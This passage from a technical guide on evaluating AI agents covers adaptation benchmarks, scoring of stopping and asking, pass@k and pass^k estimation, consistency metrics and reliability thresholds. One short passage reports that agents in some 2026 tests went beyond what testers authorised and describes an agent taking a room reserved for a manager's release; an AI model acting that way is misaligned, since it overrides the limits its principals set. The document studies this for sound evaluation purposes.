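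These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The Kaida scenario is also milder than a real surprise, because the user tells the agent in the request that Kaida may suggest something else. The agent has to remember a conditional instruction and watch for the condition, which isn't quite the same as coping with an event nobody mentioned.

### When the change breaks the plan

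STT-Arena comes closer to this, with 227 tasks that cover nine kinds of change in time, place or both, such as a flight price that rises halfway through a purchase. To build a task, a language model writes a series of tool calls that would succeed if nothing changed. A second model then runs those calls in the changing environment to confirm that the change is triggered and the original plan fails. The tasks then go through automated and human review.

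This check matters because a change doesn't test adaptation if the old plan still works. If another guest takes room 31 while the agent is booking room 9, the agent will pass even if it never notices.

In most tasks, the agent can still reach the goal by a new route after the change. In the rest, the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent passes if it recognises this and tells the simulated user. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, with 35.39% averaged over three runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32.16% and GPT-5.4-mini scored 12.92%.

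Hui and colleagues found three recurring errors in the failed runs. In the hotel, they might look like this:

- acting on an old state: the agent tries to book room 9 from a list it read before the other guest took it;
- misreading the change: the system rejects the booking, and the agent concludes that it typed the dates wrongly;
- not checking the new plan: the agent switches to room 14 and never confirms that the booking shows it.

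Only the first mistake is clearly a failure to notice that something is wrong. An agent that makes either of the other two has already noticed, so a shorter discovery delay wouldn't help it.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, partly on 2,212 example runs with these errors removed. It scored 27.17%, about the same as the much larger GLM-5.1. The training tasks were built the same way as the test tasks, so part of this gain may come from the model's familiarity with the kinds of surprises in the test.

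### Learning a rule that nobody states

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) combine hidden rules with a changing world in a grid puzzle. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, sometimes with errors, and has limited energy.

Some squares are rule tiles. If the agent uses one while its energy is high, the tile turns into a key fragment half the time. If its energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. Otherwise it becomes an empty square. The agent is told in its instructions that these tiles follow a hidden rule, but not what the rule is. By default the map starts with only two visible fragments, so the agent has to get the third from a rule tile or from a square whose contents are still undecided.

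The world changes on a fixed schedule. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the agent may jump to another place, and every 100 steps, its movement or sensing can get worse. An event log records notable events, including weather changes, so the agent can learn about them.

Each model played 50 games on each grid size. Each table cell shows the success rate, followed by the average number of steps in successful games.

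| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48%, 35 steps | 40%, 51 steps | 26%, 85 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50%, 43 steps | 28%, 37 steps | 38%, 73 steps |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48%, 31 steps | 42%, 55 steps | 32%, 53 steps |
| GPT-5 mini | 34%, 23 steps | 22%, 32 steps | 30%, 42 steps |
| Qwen3-235B | 2%, 110 steps | 0% | 0% |

The step counts make the results weaker evidence of adaptation. GPT-5 mini's successful games on the small grid took 23 steps on average, so many of them probably ended before the first weather change at step 25. Even on the largest grid, the average successful game ended before the agent's abilities got worse at step 100. A fast agent can therefore win by finishing before it has to adapt. Reporting success separately for games that lasted past each change would be more informative.

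Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that the ranking of models changes with grid size, but with 50 games, a difference of 6 percentage points is only three games. They also tested single disturbances with five games per setting, so one game changes the result by 20 points. GPT-5.2 won almost every time when it jumped every ten steps. Jumps might help it explore, but five games are too few to tell.

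*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these complications. The agent plays a series of ten short games that share a hidden factor. In one series, it must guess a number from 1 to 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the answer is higher or lower. Halving the range each time finds any number in at most ten guesses. But the answer is always 592, 781 or 926, so an agent that notices this can start with 781 and need at most two guesses.

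The response delay here is the number of games before the agent starts trying earlier answers first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still halving the full range in the ninth game. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often did the same.

An agent could reasonably assume that each game is independent if nobody says otherwise. The team therefore used three prompts: one that says nothing about a pattern, one that hints at a pattern and one that states it. The models failed in different ways under each:

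- without a hint, they often didn't look for a pattern;
- with a hint, they sometimes found the pattern but didn't use it. Gemini noted that all nine previous answers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, then opened the tenth game with 5,365;
- with the pattern stated, they sometimes followed it so closely that they broke the rules of the game or scored worse than with less information.

A low score in later games could mean that an agent gathered too little evidence or that it didn't use what it had. To separate the two, Mittal and colleagues let agent A play the first *K* games and then give its full history to agent B, which plays the rest. The score is the reward from the remaining games:

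*R*(A → B) = *r*ₖ₊₁ + … + *r*₁₀

Changing only A measures how useful A's exploration was, and changing only B measures how well B uses the evidence.

The team applied this to two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained on single games and one on whole series. When A handed over to B after the fourth guessing game, using the series-trained model as A raised the later reward by 2.5% or 14.2%, depending on which model was B. Using it as B raised the later reward by 16.4% or 29.5%, depending on which model was A. In this game, training on series had mainly improved the model's use of evidence.

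### Running a company for 500 days

In a long business simulation, many such surprises overlap. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. The agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables.

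Competitors raise customers' expectations, the economy goes up and down, and customers' preferences drift. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and sales. Many effects appear weeks after their cause. The harness clears the agent's history every simulated week and keeps only the agent's instructions and a file of notes the agent has written.

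Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and compared them with a simple program that never calls a language model. The program keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It finished with more cash than any model did in its best run.

| Agent | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
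| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

These figures replace very different ones from June 2026, when The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that three of 14 models beat the same program, with Claude Fable 5 at $47.15 million and GPT-5.5 at $21.3 million. Scores from different versions of the benchmark therefore aren't comparable.

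The program had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many settings and chose the best one. *CEO Arena* (2026), in which companies run by different agents compete for 500 days, chose its fixed program in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds. That program still ranked above five of the eight language models and never went bankrupt in 24 runs.

Since the program in CEO-Bench barely adapts, a high balance isn't evidence of adaptation, and a low one doesn't show what mistake the agent made. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with about $33,000. It could have missed a competitor's move, misjudged the economy or spent too much, and the final balance would look the same. Different behaviour can also produce similar balances. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week, while GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day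 420 but finished with nearly as much cash.

Changing one disturbance at a time is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better without the competitor. But no tested model made a profit when the simulation was shortened to 50 days, so the length of the task can't be the only difficulty.

To test how an agent responds to one event, a tester could save the company's state the day before a competitor's move and continue from it twice, once with the move and once without. If both runs use the same random events, differences in the agent's next decisions are much easier to attribute to the move. The tester would still need several pairs of runs, because a model can choose differently even when nothing has changed.

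Other business simulations have similar problems. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates one year of a startup with dishonest clients and a growing payroll. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the initial $200,000, but that figure doesn't show whether the others trusted bad clients or hired too fast. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench and its later version for offering few kinds of decision in a largely stable world. They also warn that a language model plays the supplier and may reward unrealistic promises. If it does, a good balance partly reflects how easily the agent could persuade the supplier.

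### Retrying, rerouting, asking and stopping

Noticing a change doesn't settle what to do about it. In the hotel, each of four responses can be right.

| Situation | Right response |
|---|---|
| The room search times out once | Retry the search |
| The search is down for the day, but the room calendar works | Reroute through the calendar |
| The only free ground-floor room costs €275, and the guest agreed to €260 | Ask whether she accepts the new price |
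| No ground-floor room is free, and she has said she would then keep her old dates | Stop, leave the booking alone and tell her |

A test should include more than one of these situations so that it doesn't reward a fixed habit. If every problem is a timeout, for example, an agent that retries everything will get full marks. The situations should also look alike until the decisive evidence appears, or the agent may learn to recognise the type of task instead of judging the evidence.

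*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to industrial data analysis. In 48 of its 97 tasks, the agent should follow the planned route to the end. In 18 it should divert to another analysis, and in 31 it should stop. Each task contains several decisions, and earlier results determine most of them.

For example, an agent may have to check a measuring instrument before it analyses a factory's products. The instrument fails if it causes more than 30% of the variation in the measurements or can distinguish fewer than five sizes. The agent should go on only if the instrument passes, because otherwise its analysis of the products would rest on bad measurements. Another version of the task is the same up to this point, but the data give the opposite result. The benchmark has 40 such matched decision points.

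Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of the matched decisions where they should have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have changed course or stopped. No agent got both decisions right at more than seven of the 40 points.

Agents had run the check before making most of these errors. They reported the decisive value correctly in 272 of the decisions to divert or stop, but acted on it properly in only 71 of those. Diverting was especially rare, with agents completing the right alternative route in six of 234 first attempts at the 18 diversion tasks. In the tool-fault tests, by contrast, agents usually failed because they didn't know what was wrong.

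However, the scoring program counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts therefore reviewed reports from 40 of the decisions to divert or stop and 20 of the decisions to go on. They judged the agents right in 50% of the first group, compared with 17% under the program's strict rule, and in 75% of the second group, compared with 90%. By the experts' standard, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 73 percentage points to 25.

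Whether to grade the agent's action or its report depends on what the action can affect. An extra calculation on stored data mostly wastes time if the agent then ignores the result. Changing a hotel booking has an effect whether or not the agent mentions it, so the action itself should count.

### Permission to stop

The standard instructions in DMAIC-Bench don't mention that a justified stop counts as completing the task. Peng and colleagues reran all the tasks with instructions that did. These are the percentages of correct decisions, this time including those without a matched counterpart.

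| Model | Divert or stop: standard instructions | Divert or stop: with permission | Go on: standard instructions | Go on: with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 79 | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 | 23 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-6 Astra became much better at stopping, but it also stopped or left the right course more often when it should have continued. Claude Fable 5.1 improved without making more of these errors, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. The other models stayed below 50% on decisions to divert or stop, so a bias toward finishing the task can't explain all the errors.

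In a second experiment, on 32 tasks, the instructions gave the rules for when an analysis is valid and did not mention completion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by 25 percentage points on decisions to divert or stop, with almost no loss on other decisions, but GPT-6 Astra lost 42 points on decisions to continue. An instruction that improves one model's decisions can therefore make another model too cautious, and a tester who measured only decisions to stop would miss this.

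### Scoring an agent that stops or asks

A score that rewards only completion gives an agent no reason to stop. Suppose a hotel test has 100 tasks. The agent should change the booking in 50, ask about a higher price before changing it in 25, and stop in the other 25 because no room is suitable. The guest agrees whenever the agent asks. The completion score counts every run that ends with a changed booking.

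| Invented agent | Right in the 50 "change" tasks | Right in the 25 "ask" tasks | Right in the 25 "stop" tasks | Completion score | Right responses | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks or stops | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Always stops | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Decides case by case | 45 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 85% | 83% |

The agent that never stops gets a perfect completion score, even though half of its changes are wrong. Leaving out the "stop" tasks wouldn't help, because the agent would still complete every remaining task. Averaging the scores of the three groups gives the two fixed habits the same low score, no matter how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

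A tester can also set a price for mistakes. Suppose a correct change earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *h* points and stopping earns nothing. If the change has a probability *p* of being right, acting earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*h*

Acting is then better than stopping only if *p* is greater than *h*/(1 + *h*). With no penalty, the agent should act if it has any chance of success. With a penalty of 4 points, it should act only if it is more than 80% sure of success.

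Asking needs a small penalty too, or the best strategy is to ask about everything. If each question loses *q* points and the answer always shows whether the change is right, asking is better than acting when *q* is less than (1 − *p*)*h*. Asking earns *p* − *q* on average, so it is better than stopping only when *p* is greater than *q*. With *h* = 4 and *q* = 0.2, the agent should ask if it is between 20% and 95% sure that the change is right, act above that range and stop below it. The two penalties reflect a judgement about the hotel, where waking a guest at night is worse than sending her a message.

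The test must also give the agent someone who can answer. If the simulated guest replies "I don't know" when asked about the price, the agent has asked correctly but still can't finish. It should then leave the booking unchanged, and the score should credit it both for asking and for leaving the booking alone.

Testers need separate tasks to check whether agents respect limits on their authority, because agents in some 2026 tests went beyond what their testers had authorised. In the hotel example, the agent might find a suitable room that only a manager may release. Even if the room passes every check, the agent should ask the manager before taking it. A test that checks only the final state could reward the agent for taking the room without permission.

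## Repeating runs to measure consistency

A hotel agent may ask the guest about a higher price in one run and change the booking without asking in the next, even though the task, the records and the model are the same. Repeating each task from the same starting state measures how often the agent's behavior varies like this.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks among them. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical runs should produce identical text.

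Even when a model always picks the most likely token, repeated runs often differ because the probabilities shift slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect its result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. One different word in a tool call can then change the rest of the run.

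Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to remove this variation. They tested agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and ran three small open models at temperature zero with software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Repeated runs still differed. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of its runs but solved only 20.5% of the tasks in all three runs. The two figures would be equal if every run of a task ended the same way. These differences presumably came from the environment, where a window might open a moment later in one run than in another.

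With the randomness removed, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5 but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

A simulated user adds more variation. For ThinkingBox-Bench, Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated user's replies. The checkers flagged 6.3% for a contradiction or an unsupported claim that could affect the task. The share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, so some agents may have had a less reliable simulated user than others. However, when people reviewed 60 of the flagged replies, they confirmed only about half.

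### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of succeeding in one run of a particular task. For that task,

pass@1 = *p*

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task at least once in *k* runs, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. A benchmark reports the average of each over all its tasks.

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, both succeed in 60% of their runs. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

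| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99.0% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |

A hotel could find out which requests agent A can't handle and send those to its staff. It couldn't do this with agent B, which may fail at any request. But B is more useful to someone who can check each result and try again, such as a programmer with a good set of software tests. Retrying would be harder for the hotel because a second attempt has to start from any changes the failed one made, such as putting a guest in the wrong room, whereas every run in a test starts with fresh records.

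A high pass^k also doesn't predict success with a series of different customers. A and B differ only when the same request is repeated. If five customers each bring a randomly chosen request, both agents have a 7.8% chance of satisfying all five, because each request has a 60% chance of success.

### Two real agents with nearly the same average

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 come close to this contrast. These are the results for five models on ThinkingBox-Bench, with 20 runs per task.

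| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none | pass@20 | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 79.09% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 91.12% | 30.62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 71.01% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 89.35% | 10.93% |

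GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would look about equally good on a leaderboard based on single runs, because their pass@1 scores are less than one percentage point apart. But when the runs were repeated, Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved every time, and almost five times as many that it never solved.

A high *k* also magnifies the effect of faults unrelated to the agent. The benchmark's harness retries some failed model requests, but Li and colleagues count any remaining system errors as failed runs. If such errors ruined 0.5% of runs, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs of a task only about 90% of the time.

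Repeated runs can also distinguish bad luck from consistent failure. In the industrial analysis tasks of DMAIC-Bench, Peng and colleagues gave most agents three attempts. On tasks where the agent should carry on, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in all three attempts 31% of the time, and in at least one attempt 54% of the time. On tasks where it should switch to another analysis, both figures were zero, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

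The size of the gap between an agent's best and average scores over repeated runs is more useful than the fact that a gap exists. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four runs scored higher than the average of the four in all 76 configurations. This only shows that no configuration scored the same on all four runs, because the best score is above the average whenever the scores differ. The gap reached 19.4 percentage points for a MiniMax model in the OpenCode harness on a set of software-repair tasks.

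### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Testers don't know *p*. They know only that the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, and they use one of two formulas to estimate pass^k:

combinatorial estimate = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

plug-in estimate = (*c* / *n*)ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the combinatorial estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The plug-in estimate uses the observed success rate in place of the true one.

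The two estimates can differ widely. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and *k* = 8, only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs contains no failures, so the combinatorial estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

To see which formula works better, suppose the agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 16.8%. A tester who makes ten runs will get one of these results.

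| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Combinatorial estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| Average over many testers | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The plug-in estimate is 12 points too high on average, because raising the success rate to the eighth power increases the estimate more after a lucky set of runs than it lowers it after an unlucky one. The combinatorial estimate is right on average but very noisy for a single task, taking values of 0%, 2%, 20% or 100%.

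For a benchmark's overall score, bias is a bigger problem than noise. Both estimates have a standard deviation of about 30 points on this one task. Averaging over 507 such tasks reduces the noise to about 1.3 points, but the plug-in estimate is still 12 points too high. Running each task more often would reduce the bias.

Li and colleagues chose the plug-in formula for pass^20 because the combinatorial one gives zero to every task with fewer than 20 successes, so it barely distinguishes between weak models. The plug-in formula raises Kimi-K3's published score to 17.60%, although the model passed all 20 runs on 13.4% of tasks (68 of 507).

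The published score for Claude Opus 5 doesn't seem to follow the same plug-in formula. Its 47.53% equals 241/507, the share of tasks it solved every time. The formula would also count each task with 19 successes as about a third of a solved task, and tasks with fewer successes as less. Since Claude Opus 5 solved 160 tasks in some runs but not all, the formula would almost certainly give it a higher score. Counting only tasks solved every time, Claude Opus 5 scores 47.5%, GPT-6 Astra 45.6% and Kimi-K3 13.4%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between Claude and Kimi is wider than in the published figures.

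The combinatorial formula, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is more common. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use it, and so does *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing information. Peng and colleagues count the tasks with three correct attempts out of three, which gives the same result when *k* equals *n*. Two successes in three runs give a pass^3 of 0% under the combinatorial formula, but 30% under the plug-in formula. Readers therefore need to know which formula each study used before comparing pass^k scores.

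*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents with simulated customers of different personalities, also uses the combinatorial formula. It interprets the 2.2% in the example above as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. That estimate is too low when based on one set of ten runs, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 16.8% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

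In their own tests, they ran a task about refunds 16 times with each personality, and pass^8 ranged from 23% (14 successes) to 50% (15 successes). The apparently large effect of personality could therefore come from a single failed run.

### Testing whether a change made the agent more consistent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. The team suspected that unclear instructions caused some of the inconsistency. If an instruction has several reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent may pass or fail depending on which reading it chooses.

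They rewrote the instructions to state the grader's requirements, then ran each task three times with the old and new wording. They used paired tests to compare each task's results under the two wordings, so that the large differences in difficulty between tasks wouldn't hide the effect of the wording.

McNemar's test looks only at tasks that the agent solves in all three runs with one wording but not with the other. If it gained *g* such tasks and lost *l*, the test computes

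χ² = (*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*)

If the wording made no difference, gains and losses would be about equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Gaining 30 tasks and losing 10 gives a χ² of 10, which is strong evidence of an improvement. Gaining 110 and losing 90 is also a net gain of 20 tasks, but χ² is only 2, which could easily happen by chance.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts a task that improves from no successes to two, which McNemar's test ignores. It ranks the tasks by the size of the change in their number of successes, leaving out tasks that didn't change, and adds up the ranks of those that improved. Suppose four tasks change by +1, +1, +2 and −1. The three smallest changes share the average rank of 2, and the largest has rank 4. The ranks of the improvements add up to 8 out of a possible 10, compared with an expected 5 if improvements and declines were equally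 likely.

In this table, an asterisk marks a result that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | pass@1, old → new wording | pass^3, old → new wording | Net gain in tasks solved every time (McNemar) | Average extra successes per task, out of three (Wilcoxon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | 48* | 0.327* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 22* | 0.089 |
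| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | 9 | 0.141* |

Clearer wording helped all three, but in different ways. Claude solved significantly more tasks on every run. Kimi succeeded more often but did not become clearly more consistent, and a tester who used only McNemar's test would have missed its improvement.

The rewriting drew on the grader's code, so some of the gain may come from easier tasks rather than more consistent agents, although the team tried to avoid this by leaving out details that would make a task trivial. Despite this uncertainty, a tester who finds inconsistent results should check the instructions before attributing them to the model.

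### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can succeed equally often in every run and still be unreliable in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues, whose fault-injection results came up earlier, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs;
- robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request;
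- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures;
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times and set the temperature to zero for models that allow it. They warn that the zero setting may make agents look more reliable than they are at the higher temperatures people often use.

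For the consistency of outcomes, they start with the variance of a single success or failure, *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score for one task:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

| Success rate on the task | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
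| 50% | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

Agent A from the earlier example scores 1 because each of its tasks has a success rate of either 0% or 100%. Agent B scores 0.04. But an agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so the score seems an odd measure of reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is separate from capability, so a weaker agent can be dependable within its limits even when a more capable one is not. The distinction matters in practice because a hotel can plan around requests that its agent always fails to handle. For the same reason, the consistency score should always be read alongside the success rate.

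However, an agent's average success rate limits how low its consistency score can be. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't score below 0.81 on consistency, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much. At 60%, the lowest possible score is 0.04.

Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it can't succeed exactly half the time in five runs, and its expected score is 0.2. In general, a score measured from *n* runs exceeds the true score by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average, where *p* is the chance of success, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

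Outcome consistency was low in all the models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Smaller models may also score well because the formula counts a task that a model always fails as consistent.

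Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions in each run but in different orders. This lowers their consistency score even if every order is valid, though the differences may matter to an auditor. Rewording a request still caused trouble for many models.

Newer models' confidence ratings matched their success rates better, but ratings can do this without distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. If agent B reported 60% confidence on every run, its ratings would match its success rate but wouldn't help identify the failures. On GAIA, newer models' ratings were not clearly better at separating successes from failures, and those of some of the newest models were worse.

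### Spending a fixed budget

A tester who can afford 1,000 runs could run 1,000 tasks once or 50 tasks 20 times. The choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Another set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and another set of runs might have been luckier. A formula from Li and colleagues separates these two sources:

variance of the measured pass@1 = *B*/*M* + *W*/(*M* × *N*)

Here *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs per task. *B* is the variance of the true success rate *p* between tasks, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance within a task. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the term with *W*. If the total number of runs, *MN*, is fixed, that term stays the same and only more tasks can reduce the variance. So to estimate pass@1 alone, it is best to run as many tasks as possible once each.

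One run per task cannot measure consistency. Kimi-K3's published pass rate and standard error imply that *B* is about 0.115 and *W* about 0.129. For a similar agent, 1,000 runs would give these results.

| Tasks × runs | 95% margin of error for pass@1 | Highest *k* for a combinatorial pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | ±3.1 points | 1 |
| 200 × 5 | ±5.2 points | 5 |
| 100 × 10 | ±7.0 points | 10 |
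| 50 × 20 | ±9.7 points | 20 |

If enough good tasks are available, 200 tasks with five runs each is a reasonable compromise, because it would easily distinguish agent A from agent B. More runs make sense if the tester wants to know how reliably an agent completes particular tasks, because five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate of 55%, and even 20 out of 20 are compatible with 86%.

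Good tasks are often scarcer than runs, because people have to write and check them. *ShellBench* (2026) compares models, harnesses and levels of reasoning effort on 100 everyday tasks set in realistic collections of files, and its grading criteria include safety. Two annotators had to approve each environment, and two senior reviewers had to accept each finished task. If these tasks varied in difficulty as much as the ThinkingBox tasks do for Kimi-K3, an agent's estimated score on tasks of this kind would have a margin of error of about ±6.7 points, even with unlimited runs. Small differences between agents would then be weak evidence of how they would compare on new tasks.

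### Error bars for related runs

Runs of the same task tend to have similar results. If the task is easy, for example, most of them succeed, so 20 runs of one task don't count as 20 independent pieces of evidence. Treating Kimi-K3's 10,140 runs as independent would give a margin of error of only ±1.0 point, while the published margin is about ±3.1 points.

Li and colleagues get the wider margin with a task-cluster bootstrap. A program

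1. draws 507 tasks at random from the original 507, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all;
2. keeps all 20 runs of every task it draws;
3. calculates the pass rate;
4. repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software run faster, uses the same method on 32 tasks. It does not adjust its intervals for the number of comparisons. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about three apparent differences even if all the agents were equally good.

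The better way to compare two agents on the same tasks is to calculate the difference between their scores on each task and bootstrap those differences. On ThinkingBox-Bench, Claude Opus 5's interval is 62.8% to 70.2% and GPT-5.4's is 62.2% to 68.5%. The overlap alone isn't enough to tell whether one agent is better, because both intervals include variation in task difficulty that the two agents share.

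### Setting minimum levels

A single overall score lets a strength in one area hide a serious weakness in another. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability but leave out safety. An agent that behaves well in 99% of runs and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would score 0.99 on their safety measure. They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use, with higher levels for agents that act without human review.

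The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar pass-or-fail conditions for banks and insurers. Failing a safety condition blocks approval regardless of average performance. Approval also expires, and a new model or harness can void it earlier. Results from repeated runs may no longer describe the agent a month later.

For the hotel, the conditions might look like this.

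| Measure | Minimum level | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 88% |
| pass^5 | 65% | 71% |
| Success with reworded requests, as a share of normal success | 95% | 97% |
| Bookings changed without the guest's agreement | None in 1,000 runs | 4 |

The agent would have a good average score, but the hotel should not use it yet. An agent with no such changes in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 0.3%. If the runs were instead five attempts at each of 200 tasks, the true rate could be higher.

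## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that usually manages a five-step booking change may still fail at a 50-step job, because every step is another chance to go wrong. A tester has to run tasks of several lengths to measure how quickly the success rate falls, since repeating one task doesn't reveal the decline.

### When every step carries the same risk

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task with *n* steps is

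success = *p*ⁿ

The horizon is the length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

horizon = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

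Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two agents. Sinha and colleagues, who derive this formula, argue from it that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. Doubling it from 69 steps takes an accuracy of about 99.5%, and doubling it again takes about 99.75%.

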